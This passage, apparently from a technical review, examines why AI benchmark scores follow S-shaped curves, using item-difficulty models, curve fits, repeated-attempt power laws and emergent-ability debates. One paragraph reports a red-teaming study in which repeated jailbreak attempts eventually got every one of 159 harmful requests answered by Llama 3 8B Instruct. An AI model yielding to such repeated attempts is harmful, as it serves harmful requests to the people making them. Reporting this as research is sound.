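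Test theorists have models for both kinds of item. Samejima (2000), in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, questioned the tradition of symmetric item curves and proposed raising the logistic curve to a positive power. When the power is a whole number, this gives the formula for an item with that many steps. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models*, use the complementary log-log curve, the mirror-image form, and suggest that it may suit mathematics questions that can be solved in more than one way.

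The power in Samejima's model can be hard to estimate. Wallin and Huang note that the data don't always determine the model's parameters uniquely. The table illustrates the problem, since an item with 100 steps has nearly the same curve as a harder item with ten.

Lopsided items don't necessarily produce a visibly lopsided benchmark curve. If every item has many steps of discrimination 2 and difficulties are normally distributed with a spread of 1, the skewness of the benchmark curve is only 0.18, compared with 1.14 for each item's curve. Lopsided items have a strong effect on the benchmark curve only when their difficulties are similar. Researchers would need to trace individual items' curves closely, by running many models repeatedly, to find out whether a lopsided benchmark curve comes from the items or from their difficulties.

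Fitting symmetric curves to lopsided items can also distort the capability scale. *Item Complexity*, an address on educational testing, argues that this is a likely cause of the apparent slowdown in students' gains as they move up through school, especially in mathematics. AI capability indexes that assume logistic curves could have a similar problem. If most benchmarks were lopsided in the same way, their curves would look less lopsided on the distorted scale, and the estimated pace of progress would change.

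### Fitting the two curves to real scores

Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the best score so far by date on five benchmarks. The table gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC) for each fit. AIC penalises both poor fit and extra adjustable numbers, so lower values are better.

| Benchmark | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
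| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The logistic curve fits better than the Gompertz curve on four benchmarks, but never by more than 1.3. A difference of 1.3 means the data support the logistic curve about twice as well, which is very weak evidence. The Gompertz curve fits better only on HumanEval, where its fitted ceiling is 104%, an impossible score.

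Each S-shaped curve has four adjustable parameters, so seven to ten data points are too few to test it well. With the usual correction for small samples, the straight line would have the best AIC on MMLU and HumanEval as well. A symmetric curve with an adjustable ceiling can also mimic a slow finish by levelling off early, as the logistic curve does at 94% on MMLU.

Logistic and Gompertz curves would be hard to tell apart even with more data points. With limits fixed at 0 and 100%, a well-chosen logistic curve still stays within about 4 percentage points of a Gompertz curve everywhere, while scores on OTIS Mock AIME typically differ from their fitted curve by 7 points. Because Krakauer's horizontal axis is date, a change in the pace of progress could also make a symmetric curve lopsided or a lopsided one symmetric. Growth processes unrelated to item difficulty can produce Gompertz curves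 too.

OTIS Mock AIME scores, plotted against capability, seem to be lopsided in the opposite direction from a Gompertz curve. A logistic curve fitted to the low scores was shallower than one fitted to all the data, so the log-odds rose more steeply later on. A tail of easy problems could explain the later steepening, but so could the arrival of reasoning models partway through the rise.

Item difficulties provide a more direct test for skew than the shape of the curve. For a sample from a normal distribution, the standard error of skewness is about √(6/N), or 0.37 for 43 items and 0.08 for 1,000. If researchers could measure every difficulty accurately, a Gumbel skewness of 1.14 would usually stand out even with 43 items. But an item no model has solved has no finite difficulty estimate, only a lower limit, and the hard tail consists of such items until late in the benchmark's life.

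### Repeated attempts at the same items

A tail of hard items has a similar effect when one model attempts each item many times. The horizontal axis is then the number of attempts, which researchers can count directly, so the curve's shape doesn't depend on how they estimate capability.

For a single item, the chance that k independent attempts all fail falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual problems, using earlier data from Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH. Yet the average over all the problems fell more slowly, following a power law. (They plotted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare.)

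The curve is lopsided because success rates vary between items. Easy items are usually solved within a few attempts, so the remaining failures come increasingly from items with very low success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of single-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(r − 1) near zero, the average failure rate after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−r). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies a density of this form near zero.

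Suppose a model scores 10% on each of two benchmarks with one attempt per item. On the first, every item has a 10% chance of success. On the second, the chances follow a beta distribution with an average of 10% and r = 0.3, so many items have chances very close to zero.

| Attempts per item | Items still unsolved, equal chances | Items still unsolved, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 61% |
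| 100 | 0.003% | 32% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 8% |

On the second benchmark, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of unsolved items.

The parallel with a capability curve is close. When p is small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is approximately

1 − exp(−exp(log k − log(1/p)))

If each attempt at an item succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts follows the mirror-image Gompertz curve, with log k in place of capability and log(1/p) in place of difficulty. Each item reaches 63% after about 1/p attempts and then approaches 100% quickly. If the average approaches 100% slowly, the cause must therefore be the differences in difficulty between items.

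An exception reported by Schaeffer and colleagues supports this account. In a study of repeated attempts to jailbreak models, or get them to answer harmful requests, most models' average failure rates followed a power law, but the rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster. All 159 requests succeeded against that model within the allowed number of attempts, so the data had no heavy tail near zero.

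Schaeffer and colleagues also used the distribution of single-attempt success rates to predict the power law's exponent. On simulated data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the averages. On the real data, where nobody knows the true exponent, the two methods gave similar answers when both used all the attempts.

The prediction still depends on items that the model hasn't solved. After 10,000 attempts, an item with a one-in-a-million chance of success will usually look the same as an impossible one. The method fits a smooth distribution to the success rates and assumes the distribution continues down to zero. If some unsolved items have wrong answer keys, the failure rate will level off instead of continuing to fall as the model makes more attempts.

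## What else could produce an S-shaped benchmark curve?

If a benchmark's items have sharp thresholds and their difficulties follow a logistic distribution with a spread of 1.8, its score is a logistic function of capability with a slope of 1. A benchmark of identical items, each with discrimination 1, has exactly the same curve. The same curve also results if solving some items helps with solving the rest, so that the score S grows at the rate S(1 − S).

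A scoring rule can also turn steady progress into an S-shaped curve. When scores are plotted against calendar date, the same shape can appear because developers lose interest in a benchmark or because models stop improving. These explanations fit the same overall curve but imply different results for single items, other benchmarks and the effect of compute.

### Identical items that improve together

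If all items are equally difficult, the benchmark curve is the same as the curve for a single item, and Kearns derives an S on that assumption. A model that scores 50% should then have about a 50% chance on every item. The repeated runs examined earlier contradict this, because differences between items made up about 20% to 74% of the variance in marks. However, the assumption roughly holds for Grok on the banking tasks.

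### All-or-nothing marking

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that the apparent jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers mark answers.

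If a model earns credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, its expected score is p^L, the same formula as for an item with L independent steps. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, then

p = exp(−(c/N)^k)

score = exp(−L × (c/N)^k)

where c and k are positive constants. The table uses k = 0.5.

| Parameters | Tokens right | Five-token answers entirely right |
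|---|---|---|
| c | 37% | 1% |
| 10c | 73% | 21% |
| 100c | 90% | 61% |
| 1,000c | 97% | 85% |
| 10,000c | 99% | 95% |

The same models seem to improve steadily in the middle column and to take off from almost nothing in the last.

The researchers tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped at the larger sizes, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. A larger set of test problems showed that even the smallest models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed by other researchers appeared under one of two scoring rules, which either required an exact match with the answer or gave credit for ranking the right option first.

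This account overlaps with the explanation based on difficulty spread, because answer length acts as a form of item difficulty. In the formula above, making an answer five times as long has the same effect as multiplying c by 25 (for k = 0.5). Plotted against log N, the last two columns of the table are therefore the same Gompertz curve, shifted sideways and equally steep. A benchmark with answers of different lengths has a spread of difficulty.

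Multiple-choice marking leads to a similar conclusion. A model's answer to an item flips from wrong to right when the correct option overtakes the others. If all the items were alike, they would flip together and the score would jump to the top at once. All-or-nothing marking can therefore explain why the change on a single item is abrupt, but the benchmark score can climb over several powers of ten in compute only if the items differ enough to flip at different points.

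The two accounts predict different results under partial credit. If all-or-nothing marking alone causes the flat start, a continuous score should remove it. If the start is flat because many items are too hard for weak models, those models should score low even with partial credit.

Later results are mixed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks where partial-credit scores still jumped, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. Wu and Lo found that a continuous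 score smoothed the curve for a set of Persian questions but left a sharp rise on MMLU and on an arithmetic task.

Two papers on small models also report abrupt changes under continuous measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition still split into a good cluster and a bad one when the researchers replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several properties of the models' output, such as word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time.

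These replies weaken the claim that marking explains every jump. They don't show that the item-difficulty account is right, because a skill that all the items require would also make a continuous score turn upwards at one point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Effort that grows and runs out

Developers may ignore a new benchmark, compete on it for a while, then move on when there is little left to gain. If each month's gain is proportional to that month's effort, the score rises with the running total of effort, which forms an S-shaped curve when effort rises and then falls.

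Akhtar and colleagues rely on part of this mechanism when they suggest that older benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimising for them. Ho and colleagues describe optimisation for particular benchmarks as a common concern. Unlike the item-difficulty explanation, the effort explanation predicts that scores on a benchmark start to rise when developers take an interest in it, whatever the models' general capability, and that scores on benchmarks they ignore lag behind.

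The closest test is Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks. They found no significant advantage for the reported ones, but they compared only 19 benchmarks.

The slopes are also inconclusive. WeirdML, which is on the unreported list, has a much shallower curve than ARC-AGI, which is on the reported list and has the same overall difficulty. That fits the effort account, but WinoGrande is also on the reported list and has a shallower curve than either of them.

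### Capability that levels off

A score can stop rising because the models have stopped improving. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that this is a plausible reading of METR's time horizons. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, plotted by release date. Growth on that curve was fastest on 6 June 2025 and has been slowing since.

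They also propose that a model's horizon is the product of a base capability and a multiplier for reasoning, each following its own logistic curve over time. One component can start growing quickly as the other flattens, so the product can look exponential for years. In their fit, base capability grew fastest in November 2024, and the reasoning multiplier was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. The product then levels off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

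The single logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the horizons, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased towards the logistic curve, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while these errors are measured on the raw scale, where the few longest horizons dominate the total. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say that data alone can't rule out either curve.

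Newer models have already exceeded the limit implied by the single-curve version. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth, which this version places in June 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so the ceiling should be about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 8 to 12 hours, depending on the fit. Refitting the logistic curve could still put the point of fastest growth later. The two-part version is harder to dismiss because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026.

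If scores flatten because capability does, all benchmarks should flatten together, some of them far below 100%. Under the item-difficulty account, each benchmark should flatten near its own ceiling while scores on harder ones keep rising. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, when the best score on OTIS Mock AIME was 1%. Most of the rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores came after OTIS Mock AIME scores had reached 91%. A general slowdown in capability therefore can't have caused the earlier plateaus, though one could still happen in future.

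### Solved parts that unlock others

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, explains S-shaped curves as the result of early progress making later progress possible, as when a programmer gets a rough version running and can start to debug it, or a mathematician proves a lemma and can use it in the next proof. Agents work on each of 134 tasks for at least 12 hours, and the curves plot the agent's best score so far against hours of work.

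In the theory, each task consists of many small parts that earn credit. A solved part raises the chance of solving others. If the parts are well connected, gains are proportional to the share already solved, x, times the share still unsolved:

dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

where t is time and β measures how fast solutions spread. The solution is a logistic curve in log t. The logarithm comes from a further assumption, that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do.

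The unlocking happens within each task, because the agent works on each task separately. To get one logistic curve for the whole benchmark, the derivation also assumes that most tasks reach their halfway point at about the same time and progress at about the same speed. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that if the halfway points are widely scattered, the average becomes a mixture of shifted curves. This mixture matches the item-difficulty account, with tasks as items and log time in place of capability.

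Calculating the between-item share for tasks instead of items would show which account applies. If the variance between tasks is small halfway up the curve, the tasks are progressing together, as the theory requires. A large variance would mean that much of the benchmark curve's width comes from differences between tasks. The individual curves include steady gains, long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, so the tasks don't all follow one smooth curve. According to the theory, this is because some tasks have only a few large parts.

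One experiment shows that earlier work helps later work. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 after 12 continuous hours, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Repeated luck therefore can't explain all of the gains in the 12-hour run. However, a restarted agent can't finish anything that takes more than two hours, so the continuous run could score higher even if no part unlocks another. A stricter test would give the agent some parts already solved and check whether it solved the rest faster, which it wouldn't if the difficulties were fixed and independent.

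### Why the best fit doesn't settle the matter

*EdgeBench* compared several curves on its averaged scores, which run from 0 to 100:

| Curve | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Logistic in log time | 0.390 |
| Cumulative normal in log time | 0.398 |
| Gompertz in log time | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

A straight line doesn't fit the data, but the four S-curves are within 0.014 points of one another. ByteDance's researchers say the choice can't rest on fit, and they prefer the logistic curve because it matches their mechanism. They reject the cumulative normal because it would describe progress through items whose difficulty depends on many independent factors. That is close to the item-difficulty account, so the logistic curve's good fit is not independent evidence for unlocking.

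They suggest that the curves could be told apart by where they are steepest, which is at 50% of the ceiling for a logistic or normal curve, near 37% for a Gompertz curve and near 63% for a Weibull curve. This can't distinguish unlocking from item difficulty, though, because a symmetric spread of difficulties also puts the steepest point at 50%. Berkson had the same problem with mortality data in the 1940s, when he observed that one curve could pass for either a cumulative normal or a logistic.

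Benchmark scores across models don't distinguish a logistic curve from a straight ramp. In the cross-validation by Ho and colleagues, R² was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the ramp, even though the ramp implies that item difficulties are evenly spread rather than clustered around a middle value.

In the same table of their paper, the AIC favours the logistic curve by 18, which would normally count as strong evidence. Both models have 253 adjustable parameters. Two standard measures therefore favour different curves. Even if the logistic curve clearly fit better, identical items, spread-out difficulties and unlocking would all remain possible explanations.

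### Data that can separate the accounts

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability has emerged, including scoring on a continuous scale and separating results by difficulty. Four kinds of data would be most informative about the accounts above.

| Data | Has anyone run the test? | What the results favour |
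|---|---|---|
| The same items answered by many models | Yes, on many benchmarks | Differences in difficulty over identical items, though many items don't improve steadily |
| Separate curves for easy and hard items | Yes, mostly with small models | Differences in difficulty, with some early declines that the running total doesn't predict |
| Difficulty fixed before testing | Yes, mainly on software tasks | Item difficulty, though all-or-nothing marking also fits |
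| The same benchmark against compute and date | Only in part | Weak evidence against effort or a general slowdown as the main cause |

#### The same items, many models

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) calculated the correlation between score and training compute for each item on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of small models. On ARC Challenge, the probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of items. When they compared the correct answer only with the listed options, the share fell to about 40%. As models grow, probability also moves between the wrong options, and a wrong option can gain faster than the right one. The Brier score didn't restore the correlation, so replacing right-or-wrong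 marks with a continuous score isn't enough to recover smooth progress on these items.

The correlations were even lower for accuracy, but this further drop isn't evidence against thresholds, because even an item that flips once from wrong to right has a rank correlation with compute of at most 0.87, and below 0.75 if it flips within the first or last quarter of the models. The fall from 90% to 40% is harder to reconcile with the running total, because it occurs before anyone marks the answers right or wrong.

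#### Easy and hard items

Truong and colleagues' transfer from the easy half of the items to the hard half supports the view that the items draw on a shared ability and differ in difficulty. Wu and Lo predicted a jump in accuracy by fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the compute level where accuracy starts to rise sharply. The average of the two curves, converted to accuracy, forecast the larger models' results on MMLU, Persian questions and arithmetic better than a logistic curve fitted to overall accuracy.

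The larger models weren't used to rate the questions, which makes this a better test than sorting by all the models' results. But Wu and Lo chose the take-off point by eye from the full accuracy curve, and they picked polynomials to fit shapes they had already seen. The forecast is evidence that accuracy changes differently on easy and hard questions. It also depends on accuracy on hard questions falling before it rises, which the running total doesn't predict.

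#### Difficulty fixed in advance

METR bases task length on how long people take, so the tendency of models to fail longer tasks can't be circular. This tendency rules out identical items on that suite. However, all-or-nothing marking would produce the same tendency, because longer tasks usually have more steps to get right. Cui and colleagues edited what GSM8K questions required, and accuracy changed in the predicted direction even though the final answer was still a single number. A model still has to get its intermediate steps right, so the edits separate difficulty from the marking rule but not from the number of steps.

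#### Compute against date

Models trained with more compute usually come out later, so this test needs models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. GPT-4 and Falcon-7B came out within about a month of each other, yet their GSM8K scores are 85 points apart. Release date and publicity can't explain that gap, although OpenAI may have put more effort into mathematics than Falcon's developer did.

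A cleaner test would be to train models with one fixed recipe and increasing compute until the score levelled off. This would hold effort and the pace of the field constant, so any S-shape would have to come from the items, the marking or the way training compute turns into capability. Owen's logistic curves against compute don't hold these factors constant, because they pool model families and years. The DataDecide models share recipes, but the largest has 1 billion parameters, which is too small to show the top of most benchmark curves.
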